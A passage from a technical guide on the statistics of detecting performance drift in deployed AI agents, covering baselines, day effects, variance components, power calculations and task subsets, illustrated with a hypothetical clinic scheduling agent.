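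On a shared server the slowdown can be much larger. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. All 11 had to use the slower method, and total output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured the time to generate one more token for each of 32 requests, which rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Their own system, CoRun, took 32.6 milliseconds. It processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size, so it can keep most of the fast software. *EigenAI* (2026) reports an added delay of only 1.8% with its developers' own GPU code. The slowdown clearly depends on the implementation, and it will probably keep shrinking.

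Fixing the arithmetic doesn't always make even the model's output repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the serving program's scheduler and cache can also change the output, because they decide which tokens and stored results reach the GPU. An operator who rents a model through an API can't choose the provider's software. *Agents of Discovery* notes that in 2025 OpenAI's API did not let users set a *seed*, the number that makes random draws repeatable.

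Serving software cannot remove variation that comes from the environment. Zhao and colleagues guarantee the same output for the same prompt and seed on the same hardware and software. But after an agent's first tool call, the prompt includes whatever the tool returned. If the clinic's API time-stamps its responses, a call times out, or another patient has just taken the 9:30 slot, the prompt changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

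Repeatable inference is also unsuitable for estimating p_i, the agent's success probability on a task. A hundred runs with the same seed and the same tool responses are identical, so they show only whether that one sequence of draws succeeds. The operator has to vary the seed to learn how often the agent succeeds in general. With a fixed seed, even a harmless new field in the API's responses can change every trajectory. Some tasks will then switch from success to failure and others the reverse, although no p_i has changed. Repeatable inference is more useful later, when an engineer wants to replay one failed run with a single tool response altered.

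### The same agent on different machines

The machine that hosts an agent is part of its environment, and it can affect success more than chance does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of programming and computing tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The six test settings differed only in the memory and processing power available to the agent. Each task comes with a recommended amount. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than in the strictest setting, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

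Most of the gain came from new approaches that the extra memory made possible, rather than from preventing crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet success rose by almost 4 points. On one statistical task, some models began by installing many software packages. Under strict limits, the machine ran out of memory before these models had written any code, while models that programmed the mathematics directly stayed within the limits.

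The size of the effect depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. A clinic agent that sends short requests to an API may need very little memory, so its operator might see no effect. But if a hosting company permanently lowers its memory limits, an agent that needs the memory will drift, and its operator will find no change in the records of the model, prompts or tools.

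Anthropic recommends specifying the resources a task is guaranteed and the higher level at which the system stops it, with enough room between them for brief peaks in use. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted this method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with generous resources to find limits that don't affect the scores, and they raised the time limit to eight hours. They also introduced a useful rule for version numbers. A change to the agent's environment requires everyone to rerun the tasks, while a change to the scoring only requires them to regrade stored results.

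A test set can also go out of date even if no one edits it. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that when its maintainers revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, pass rates rose most on tasks that had been failing because of drift, unsuitable resources or unclear specifications. An operator who keeps the wording of a task constant still has to check that the software the task relies on hasn't changed.

### Collecting the baseline

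The baseline is a record of how the unchanged agent behaves over repeated runs. Before collecting it, the operator should list everything that is supposed to stay constant: the model version, temperature, prompts, harness version, tool descriptions, machine resources and judge. It also helps to save the tools' raw responses. If a tool's API changes partway through, the baseline no longer describes one unchanged agent, and the saved responses may be the only evidence of the change.

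The timing of the runs matters as much as their number. Tschisgale and Wulff found signs of daily and weekly rhythms in GPT-4o. They advise measuring at evenly spaced times over one or more whole weeks, at least daily and ideally hourly, with several repeats each time. Anthropic also suggests running tests at several times of day and on several days. Its engineers had the impression that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the API's response time did, but they have not measured this.

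For the clinic, a reasonable baseline would be 50 booking tasks, each run four times a day for 14 days, for a total of 2,800 runs. The four daily rounds could start at 2 a.m., 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. Using the same 50 tasks every day ensures that differences between days aren't caused by differences between tasks. The order should be shuffled so that the hardest tasks don't always run during the API's busiest minutes.

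When an agent's results are missing, it is better to leave the gap and note its cause than to fill it with an average. Tschisgale and Wulff lost 24 hours of data to a technical fault and filled the nine empty time points with the overall average, which made little difference because they had 702 time points in all. But an agent's results often go missing because a tool was down, and using the average would hide the bad days that a baseline is supposed to record.

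### Comparing the agent with itself

An *A/A test* applies the planned comparison to two sets of results from the same configuration. (The name comes from the A/B test, which compares two versions.) Since nothing has changed, every significant difference is a false alarm. At the 5% significance level, about 5% of these comparisons should produce a false alarm. A much higher rate means the operator is underestimating the noise.

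In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an agent seven times on 18 questions without changing its configuration. The agent came with a benchmark of financial research questions, was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could search the web and US company filings. A judge model checked its answers against 149 criteria. The agent met 119, 116, 120, 123, 105, 116 and 109 of them over the seven rounds, so the best and worst rounds were 12 percentage points apart. Between one round and the next, 15 to 28 criteria switched between pass and fail. The total bill changed by up to 17%, and the cost of a single question ranged from 0.16 to 5.43 times what it had been in the previous round.

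Variation this large can easily be mistaken for improvement. Galeone and colleagues also ran an automatic procedure that altered the agent and kept any change that raised the pass rate by at least one point in a single round. It kept one change for a gain of seven criteria, the same as the difference between the last two identical rounds. The final configuration scored 14 points higher on the questions used for tuning, but only 1.5 points higher on nine new questions (95% confidence interval −5.3 to 7.2).

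An A/A test on these data would also expose the subtler mistake of treating the 149 criteria as independent results. On average, about 20 of them switched between pass and fail from one round to the next. If each had switched independently, the number passed would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 across rounds. The actual figure is 6.3. Criteria for the same question tend to fail together, because an agent that opens the filing for the wrong year gets several numbers wrong at once. The agent opened the wrong year's filing for Amazon in six of the seven rounds, and for three other companies in only some rounds. Day effects may also have contributed, since the agent used live search tools, but seven rounds are too few to separate the two causes.

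The two sides of an A/A test have to differ in the same way as the two sides of the real comparison. An operator who plans to compare one day before an API update with one day after it should run the A/A test on pairs of days with no update between them. Splitting each day's runs at random into two groups would not measure day effects, because a slow API would lower both groups' success rates equally. With 1,000 runs a day, a success rate of 80% and day effects with a standard deviation of 2 points, the ordinary formula for independent runs would give a false alarm in about 29% of comparisons between days with no update. With random halves of the same day, it would give the expected 5%, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the formula works for comparing different days.

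Fourteen days make 91 possible pairs, but each day appears in 13 of them. The pairs are far from independent, so the share of false alarms among them is only a rough check. To find the source of the excess noise, the operator has to split the variance.

### Splitting the variance into task, day, run and judge

A simple model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + task effect + day effect + run effect + judge effect

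If the effects are independent, their variances, called *variance components*, add up to the total variance. To isolate one component, the operator repeats one thing and keeps the rest constant.

| Component | What to repeat | What to keep constant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The scoring | The trajectory |
| Run | The run | The task and the day |
| Day | The whole test set, on other days | The tasks |
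| Task | Other tasks, several runs each | The days |

The judge's component is zero if a program checks the final state of the calendar. If a model does the scoring, the operator can measure the component by having the model rescore stored trajectories. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reports three repetitions each of running the agent and of scoring the same trajectories. The standard deviations across agent runs were 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for KIMI 2.6. Across rescorings, they were 0.95 and 0.79. KIMI's figures can't both be accurate, because each rerun is also scored afresh and so reruns should vary at least as much as rescorings. Three repetitions are too few to tell such small components apart.

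Judges differ a lot in consistency. Galeone and colleagues had their judge vote three times on every criterion, and the votes split in only 12 of 1,043 cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores arose between repeated scorings of the same answer. An operator therefore has to test the judge in use. Rescoring trajectories on the day they were produced measures only the judge's random variation, not whether the judge becomes stricter over the months.

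Differences between runs usually account for more of the variance than the judge does. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to callers, repeated conversations accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance in the measures that a model judged, the judge for 6% to 38%, and differences between scenarios for up to 47%. The analysis has no separate term for days, so these shares include any day effects. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied the instructions, time limit, model and other settings of an agent that does scientific programming. Even though they compared 432 configurations, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration. These percentages depend on what else the researchers varied, so an operator can't apply them to another agent.

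The clinic's operator can calculate the run component directly. If a task succeeds c times in m runs on one day, its variance within that day is estimated by

c(m − c) / (m(m − 1))

If two of the four runs succeed, the sample variance is 4/12, or 0.33, and if all four succeed, it is zero. Single values are very rough, but the average over 50 tasks and 14 days is much more reliable. Suppose that average is 0.10. It includes any noise from the judge and any effect of doing the four runs at different hours.

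For the day component, the operator computes the success rate of each day and the variance of the 14 rates. Because every day has the same tasks, the task effects cancel. But the daily rates would vary even without day effects, because each averages only 200 runs. So the operator subtracts that part:

day variance = variance of the daily rates − run variance / runs per day

Dividing the run variance of 0.10 by 200 gives 0.0005, a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the daily rates actually have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, their variance is 0.0009. Subtracting 0.0005 leaves a day variance of 0.0004, a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

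Fourteen days are too few to estimate the day effect's standard deviation precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 4.3 points, so the data are barely enough to show that there is a day effect. More runs per day would narrow the interval, but even with unlimited runs on each of the 14 days it would still run from about 1.4 to 3.2 points. Only more days could narrow it further.

### The intraclass correlation

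Researchers often summarize the split between tasks and runs in a single number. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = task variance / (task variance + variance within tasks)

When each run either succeeds or fails, the variance between tasks is the variance of the p_i, where p_i is the agent's probability of success on task i, and the variance within tasks is the average of p_i(1 − p_i). An agent that succeeds with probability 0.7 on every task has an ICC of 0, while one that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the others has an ICC of 1, although both have a pass@1 of 0.7.

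In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) estimated the intraclass correlation (ICC) for agents that answer questions using search, mostly from 64 runs per question. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, where the agent has to combine facts from several documents. GPT-4o had the lowest ICC, on GAIA's hardest level, where it answered 6.6% of questions correctly and about 70% of the variance came from repeating the same questions. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly on that level, with an ICC of 0.63. The ICC estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks, but needed 32 or more for complex reasoning.

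Their formula overestimates the ICC when there are few runs per task, because it takes the task variance from the spread of the observed averages, and part of that spread is chance. With four runs per task, an agent that has the same success probability on every task would get an ICC of about 0.2 instead of 0. With 64 runs, the error is negligible. Dividing the within-task variance by the number of runs per task and subtracting the result from the task variance corrects the error.

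The ICC is useful for describing a baseline, but it is a poor measure of drift because it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues propose trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. But suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.5 on half the tasks in a test set and 0.9 on the other half, which gives an ICC of 0.19. If a repair to the API lifts every task to 0.95, the ICC drops to 0, although the agent is now better and steadier on every task. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) rejects the ICC for a similar reason, which is that it breaks down when well-behaved agents score close to the maximum. It instead uses the average standard deviation within a task, which would correctly fall in this example.

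On a programming benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found ICCs between 0.59 and 0.95 and concluded that repeated runs can improve predictions of success on other tasks only up to a point. This limit does not apply to an operator who runs the same fixed test set before and after a change. That comparison is limited instead by day-to-day variation.

### The floor under a comparison of two days

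Suppose the clinic's operator runs the test set on one day in March and one day in June, and day effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the two rates includes both day effects, so its standard error is at least √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, no matter how many runs the operator does each day. A fall of 5 points would not be significant at the 5% level, which requires a difference of at least 1.96 × 2.8, or 5.5 points.

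With D days on each side and m runs per day, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × (day variance + run variance / m) / D)

The following figures use the clinic's run variance of 0.10 and a day effect of 2 points.

| Runs on each side | Days on each side | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.8 points |
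| 1,000 | 5 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 points |

A thousand runs spread over five days give a more precise estimate of the long-run rate than any number of runs on one day. The day effect accounts for only 0.4% of the variance of single runs within each task (0.0004 of 0.1004), but because of it, a thousand runs on one day provide only about as much information about the long-run rate as 200 independent runs.

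The formula assumes that the days are independent, and often they aren't. A fault in the scheduling API might last from Tuesday to Thursday, and those three days would then provide little more information than one. If the API is always slower on Mondays, a comparison of five days that include a Monday with five that don't will be biased. Covering whole weeks on both sides of the comparison avoids this bias. The baseline can show whether neighbouring days resemble each other. If they do, the operator should treat blocks of several days, or whole weeks, as the unit to repeat.

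The floor is also uncertain because it depends on the estimated day effect. After the 14-day baseline above, the day effect's standard deviation could be anywhere from 0 to 4.3 points, so the floor for comparing two single days could be anywhere from 0 to 6.1 points. Continuing to run the test set on a smaller scale, perhaps with one run per task each day, slowly narrows that range and gives the operator more ordinary days to compare with an unusual one.

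## How many runs a comparison needs

Once an operator knows how much an unchanged agent's results vary from run to run, they can use simple arithmetic to check whether a planned comparison can detect the change that matters. This is worth doing before paying for any of the comparison's runs, because the planned comparison is often unable to detect a change of that size.

### Power and the smallest detectable change

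*Power* is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size when that change exists. The *smallest detectable change*, often called the minimum detectable effect, is the smallest change that a test detects with a chosen power. Researchers usually choose 80%, so the test will miss one in five real changes of that size.

The operator first has to decide how small a change the comparison should be able to detect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends choosing the smallest change that would alter a decision and writing it down before the results arrive. The clinic might call its software supplier over a fall of 5 points but not over a fall of 1, in which case the extra runs needed to detect the smaller fall would be wasted.

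If the success rate is p₁ before a change and p₂ after it, the number of independent runs needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, at which a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all results would fall below the threshold. For 80% of results to exceed it, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The square of 2.8 is about 7.85.

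For a fall from 80% to 75%, the part in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475, so the operator needs 7.85 × 0.3475/0.05², or about 1,090 runs on each side. Detecting a fall to 70% takes only about 290, and a fall to 78% about 6,500, because halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the runs needed. Raising the power to 90% takes a third more runs. An operator who cares only about falls can use a one-sided test with a fifth fewer runs, but then has to ignore any rise, however large.

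With n runs per condition, the same arithmetic gives a smallest detectable change of about 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n). *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tests whether emotional stories sway a model's approval decisions, applies this formula to 20 runs per condition, where only a change of more than 40 percentage points would be detectable. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on more than 14,000 pooled decisions, which lowers the smallest detectable change to about 2 points.

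A test with too few runs also exaggerates the changes it does find. Suppose the success rate really falls from 80% to 75% and the operator does 200 runs on each side, which gives the test about 22% power. Only an observed fall of more than 8 points reaches significance, so significant falls average nearly 11 points, about twice the true size. After a non-significant result, some analysts calculate power from the difference they observed. Jarmak calls this circular, since a small observed difference always yields low power. The useful figure is the smallest change the test could detect with its number of runs.

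A comparison with only a few runs can rank the weaker agent first. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) scores coding agents from 0 to 1 on a prediction task. With three runs of each of two agents on the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Detecting the widest gap between two agents on one model, 0.0053, would have taken about 66 runs of each. Jarmak ran two configurations once each, and one led by 0.054. With three runs of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035, and a 0.300 lead on one task, which had contributed to the original difference, disappeared.

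### What rerunning the same tasks saves

The figure of 1,090 runs applies when every run uses a new task drawn at random, so one side may get more of the hard tasks by luck. If the operator runs the same tasks equally often on both sides, only run-to-run variance remains. The variance of a single run is then the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the tasks instead of p(1 − p), where p_i is the agent's success probability on task i and p is its overall success rate.

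Suppose 70 tasks succeed with probability 0.95 and 30 with probability 0.45. The overall rate is 80%, so p(1 − p) is 0.16. But the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.7 × 0.0475 + 0.3 × 0.2475, or 0.108, a third less. If an API update then lowers every task's success probability by 5 points, the variance after the update is 0.135 instead of 0.1875. To detect the drop, the operator needs about 760 runs on each side of the update instead of 1,090.

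Rerunning the same questions reduces variance by a proportion equal to the intraclass correlation. At the values Mustahsan and colleagues measured for search agents, this would save between about a third and three quarters of the runs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a comparable figure for programming. Three models in three harnesses attempted 642 tasks, and the task explained 32% of the variance in success, against 2.7% for the model and 0.3% for the harness. An operator testing one agent would probably save more than 32% of the runs, because that figure covers only the difficulty that all nine combinations shared.

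However, the conclusion covers only those tasks. If an update affects 2% of the kinds of request that patients make, there is a 36% chance that 50 randomly chosen tasks include none of them. In that case, rerunning the same tasks would never reveal the problem.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for conclusions that reach beyond the test set. It was derived for comparing two models on the same questions, but it works equally well for one agent before and after a change:

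number of tasks = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / Δ²

Δ is the size of the change, σ₁² and σ₂² are the run variances on the two sides, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of runs per task. The new quantity, ω², is the variance between tasks in how much the true success probability changed. In the paper's example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6, because more runs don't reduce ω². An operator who only wants to know about these particular tasks can leave ω² out.

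For an agent, ω² may be large because a changed tool often breaks one kind of request without affecting the others. If one task in ten falls by 50 points and the rest don't change, the average fall is 5 points, but ω is 15 points. With 50 tasks, the estimated fall for patients in general would have a standard error of 15/√50, or 2.1 points, even after unlimited runs. A fixed test set is therefore better for detecting a change than for estimating how much patients will notice.

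### Counting in rounds

Bjarnason and colleagues plan comparisons in rounds of the whole benchmark. If σ is the standard deviation of pass@1 between rounds, the number of rounds on each side is 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)². They worked this out for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations among their 12 configurations:

| Change to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points | Task attempts per side at σ = 1.5 |
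|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 rounds | 36 rounds | 51 rounds | 18,000 |
| 2 points | 2 rounds | 9 rounds | 13 rounds | 4,500 |
| 5 points | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 1,000 |

Detecting a 2-point change takes nine rounds of 500 task attempts on each side, or 9,000 attempts in total. The paper's 60,000 attempts used 25.58 billion tokens, so at the same rate the comparison would use about 3.8 billion. For 95% power, each side needs 15 rounds instead of nine.

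The number of rounds needed depends on the size of the test set. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation between rounds would be about √10 times as large, so the operator would need about ten times as many rounds. The total number of task attempts would stay the same, which makes it the better unit for planning.

The smallest entries are also too low for an operator who doesn't already know σ, which Bjarnason and colleagues treat as known. If the operator has to estimate σ from the same two rounds on each side, the test for a 5-point change needs a much higher threshold, and its power drops from above 80% to about 45%. Estimating the run variance from the individual tasks or from an earlier baseline avoids most of this loss.

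Jarmak cites a recommendation from reinforcement learning research to do at least 20 pilot runs. With 20 rounds, the estimate of the standard deviation between rounds is still typically off by about 16%. The required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, so that number would be off by about a third, and it makes sense to add a margin.

### Dividing a budget among days, tasks and repeats

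The operator can spend runs on more tasks, on more repeats of each task or on more days. With N tasks, K runs per task per day, and D days on each side, the variance of the estimated change is

ω²/N + 2 × day variance/D + 2 × run variance/(N × K × D)

More repeats reduce only the last term. More days reduce both the last term and the middle term, which sets the floor described earlier for a comparison of two single days. More tasks reduce the first and last terms, but the first matters only if the conclusion has to apply to tasks outside the test set.

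The following standard errors use the clinic's run variance of 0.10, a day effect of 2 points, and the ω of 15 points from the example above.

| Tasks × runs per task per day × days | Runs per side | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 40 × 1 | 2,000 | 3.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 50 × 4 × 10 | 2,000 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 200 × 1 × 10 | 2,000 | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |
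| 50 × 80 × 10 | 40,000 | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |

Once the runs are spread over ten days, using 200 tasks instead of 50 makes no difference to the question about the test set, but it helps a lot with the question about all requests, more than doing twenty times as many runs of the original 50 tasks.

More repeats help little once the run term is smaller than the others. With the clinic's figures, the run and day terms are equal at 250 runs a day (0.10/0.0004). Doubling the daily runs from there reduces the sum of the two terms by only a quarter, while doubling the number of days halves it. An operator who can afford more than about 250 runs a day should normally spend the extra on more days.

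For a single score, Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend adding tasks before adding repeat runs. They calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. They assumed that the variance between tasks was five times the variance within them, a higher ratio than they measured for any agent. The lowest ratio they measured would still give a reduction of about 61%. The advantage is smaller in a before-and-after comparison on the same tasks, because most of the difference in difficulty between tasks cancels.

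*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests agents for discrimination in hiring, lending and medical triage, includes a simulation that also favors more sets of cases over more repeats. For a difference of half a standard deviation, 24 matched sets of cases with two repeats gave 66% power, while 12 sets with three repeats gave 48% at almost the same cost.

Adding tasks does little to reduce uncertainty that comes from another source. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of model rankings on 22 benchmarks, using a scale from 0 to 1. Where the main problem was that only a few harnesses had been tried, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. They recommend finding the largest source of uncertainty and spending the budget there. For the clinic, which uses one harness, that source is likely to be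 differences between days or the choice of tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task resemble each other, so they can also provide less information than an equal number of independent runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans an experiment with three runs from each of 288 starting points across 144 tasks, or 864 runs per side. The paper estimates that these are equivalent to only 400 to 550 independent runs, which makes the smallest detectable change 8 to 10 points. An earlier draft gave 4 to 5 points, which the paper now says didn't follow from its own formula. The new figure leaves out any gain from comparing the same starting points on both sides, so it may be too high.

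The operator can also divide the runs unevenly among the tasks. In the set with 70 reliable and 30 erratic tasks, the erratic tasks produce most of the noise. The most efficient division runs each task in proportion to √(p_i(1 − p_i)), which here gives each erratic task about 2.3 times as many runs as each reliable one. This reduces the variance by about 15% for the same total number of runs. The operator must then average within each task before averaging over tasks, or the extra runs of the harder, erratic tasks will lower the score.

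When a design is too irregular for a formula, the operator can estimate its power by simulation, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends for research on language. For the clinic, a program would assign every task a success probability from the baseline, add random day effects, lower some of the probabilities by the change the operator wants to detect, and generate a full set of simulated results. It would then apply the planned test to them. After several thousand repetitions, the share of significant results is the estimated power.

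The simulation has to match the real design. An earlier version of *AgentFairBench* simulated one call per case although the experiment averaged two or three, so it understated the power by about half. Simulating different kinds of change is also useful, because a 50-point drop in a tenth of the tasks and a 5-point drop in all of them can have different chances of being detected.

### Rare but serious failures

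Booking an appointment under the wrong patient's name is much worse than failing to book one, and it should also be much rarer. The operator can learn almost nothing about such a failure from pass@1, which falls by only 0.2 percentage points if the failure's frequency rises from one run in 1,000 to three.

If n independent runs contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the *rule of three*). This is because the probability of seeing no failures at a failure rate of p is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With no failures in 300 runs, the upper bound is therefore about 1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses the rule to plan its tests and needs a few hundred runs in every condition to support a claim that an agent causes damage in under 1% of runs.

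A test that finds no failures is easy to overrate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. A test with 313 prompts would have a 73% chance of finding no harmful answers. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest test set the paper reviewed had 2,100.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports this problem in an experiment that made tools fail at random at very low rates, with up to 50 trials in each group. None of the 90 groups at the three lowest rates contained a tool failure. This was expected, since 50 trials at a rate of 0.1% have a 95% chance of containing no failures, but an analyst could have mistaken it for a finding about the model.

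Detecting a rise in a rare failure takes far more runs than putting an upper bound on its rate. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, the two-proportion formula gives about 7,800 runs on each side, with about 8 failures expected before the change and 23 after it. An exact test, which is safer with such small counts, needs somewhat more. An operator who runs 300 tests before an update and 300 after it has little chance of noticing this rise. Even at the higher rate, 41% of 300-run batches contain no failures.

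The clinic can instead count a more common event that comes before the serious one. Suppose the agent tries to open the wrong patient's record in 5% of runs, and a check in the harness stops all but one attempt in fifty. Serious failures then occur in 0.1% of runs. If an update triples the attempt rate to 15%, the operator can detect the change with about 140 runs on each side by counting attempts, compared with 7,800 by counting serious failures. This only works if the check stays as effective as before, so the operator has to test it separately. The clinic can also get a large sample from records of real patients' requests, though nobody may notice a wrong booking until the patient complains.

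All these figures apply only if the test runs include the conditions under which the failure happens. If the agent confuses patients only when two of them share a name, 3,000 runs without such a pair won't reveal the failure. It's better to create that situation deliberately and report its failure rate separately.

### Choosing a subset of tasks

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports median costs from a public leaderboard of $0.44 per task for τ-bench's airline customer service and $3.26 for SWE-bench programming. The comparison above, with 760 runs on each side, would cost about $670 at the τ-bench price and nearly $5,000 at the SWE-bench price. Many researchers have therefore looked for small subsets of tasks that can stand in for a whole benchmark.

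Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the ranking of agents stayed almost the same. The full scores were harder to predict from the remaining tasks. With the best selection methods, a subset explained 90% of the variation in full scores in the easiest test, but only 65% when the agents used a harness not used in the selection. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark for drift checks.

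Tasks of medium difficulty are the most informative when a change makes every task harder by the same amount on the log-odds scale. One run of a task with a 50% success rate is then worth about five runs of a task with a 95% success rate. But a changed API rarely makes every task a little harder. It's more likely to break one function that used to work nearly every time, and the filter removes the tasks that succeed that often. Ndzomga's percentages also describe a population of agents, so a task that half of them solve may be one that the clinic's agent always solves.

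*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to drift, in which developers repeatedly test one agent as they change it. The method groups tasks by how often the agent solved them in earlier runs, then picks the tasks with the most typical trajectories from each group. Running only 10% of the tasks cut token use from 3.44 billion to 345 million, and the score was typically within 5 points of the score on the full set.

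Most of that accuracy came from the grouping. When the developers changed the model, random 10% subsets had a typical error of 7.3 points. Drawing at random within the groups reduced it to 5.0 points. Choosing by trajectory lowered the average error by only another 3% to 11% for the smallest subsets, although it gave more protection against an unlucky draw. With random draws within the groups, the worst error over all later tests was usually about 10 points, but it reached 23 points for the unluckiest draw.

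Elaborate methods of selecting tasks can do worse than random selection. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares ways of choosing 32 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. The score on a random subset differed from the full-benchmark score by 5.9 points on average. The best method reduced the difference to 4.4 points, but a method based on a statistical model of difficulty increased it to 8.1. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which selects questions for language models, a random fifth of one benchmark had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 9.7 and 15.1 for two versions of a more complicated method. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites earlier work in which random sampling worked especially well for systems that had not been used in the selection.

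When measuring drift, these errors cancel if they are the same before and after an update, as when a subset is 5 points too easy both times. But a smaller subset also means fewer runs, which increases the run-to-run noise. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points for 500 tasks, the smallest detectable change between one round before and one round after is about 6 points. With a typical subset of 50 tasks, it is about 19. Running the subset ten times reduces it to 6 points again, but costs as much as running the full set once. A subset saves money only if its tasks are more informative than average or if the operator can accept a less sensitive test.

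A reasonable compromise is for the clinic to group its tasks by API function and past success rate, then draw a few at random from each group. It should reuse this subset for frequent checks and run the full set for updates and suspicious results.

There are less risky ways to reduce the number of runs. If the baseline already contains 2,800 runs of the same tasks and nothing else has changed since then, the operator needs about 480 new runs instead of 760 to detect the 5-point fall. Tests designed to stop early can reduce the number further when the change is large.

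### Runs and days by size of change

The table below shows what a comparison needs to detect a fall from 80% at 5% significance and 80% power. The column for the same tasks uses the set with 70 reliable and 30 erratic tasks and assumes that the fall is equal across all of them. The last column adds a day effect of 2 points, known from a baseline, and assumes 200 runs a day. An operator who has to estimate the day effect from the days being compared should plan for at least a week on each side, even for large changes. Most operators cannot detect a fall of 1 point, because few environments stay constant for the 300 days the comparison would take.

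| Fall in success rate | Runs per side, new tasks each time | Runs per side, same tasks | Days per side with a day effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,600 | 17,300 | 150 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 4,450 | 38 |
| 3 points | 2,940 | 2,020 | 18 |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 760 | 7 |
| 10 points | 290 | 210 | 2 |
| 20 points | 80 | 60 | 1 |

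## Testing before and after a known change

Suppose the clinic's software supplier announces that version 2 of the scheduling API will replace version 1 on 1 June. The operator can run the fixed test set before and after that date, then test whether the agent's success rate has changed. Because the supplier set the date, the operator can use ordinary statistical tests. An operator who picks the date by looking for a dip in the logs needs the stricter methods for changes of unknown date.

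### One data set, several tests

These invented results show how many of four runs succeeded on each of ten tasks.

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 30 of 40 |
| After | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 23 of 40 |

The success rate fell from 75% to 57.5%. An *unpaired* comparison of proportions treats the two sets of 40 runs as unrelated samples. The standard error of the difference is √(0.75 × 0.25/40 + 0.575 × 0.425/40), or 10.4 points, and the fall of 17.5 points is 1.7 times that. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this big would occur by chance about 9% of the time (a *p-value* of 0.09), so the fall is not significant at the 5% level.

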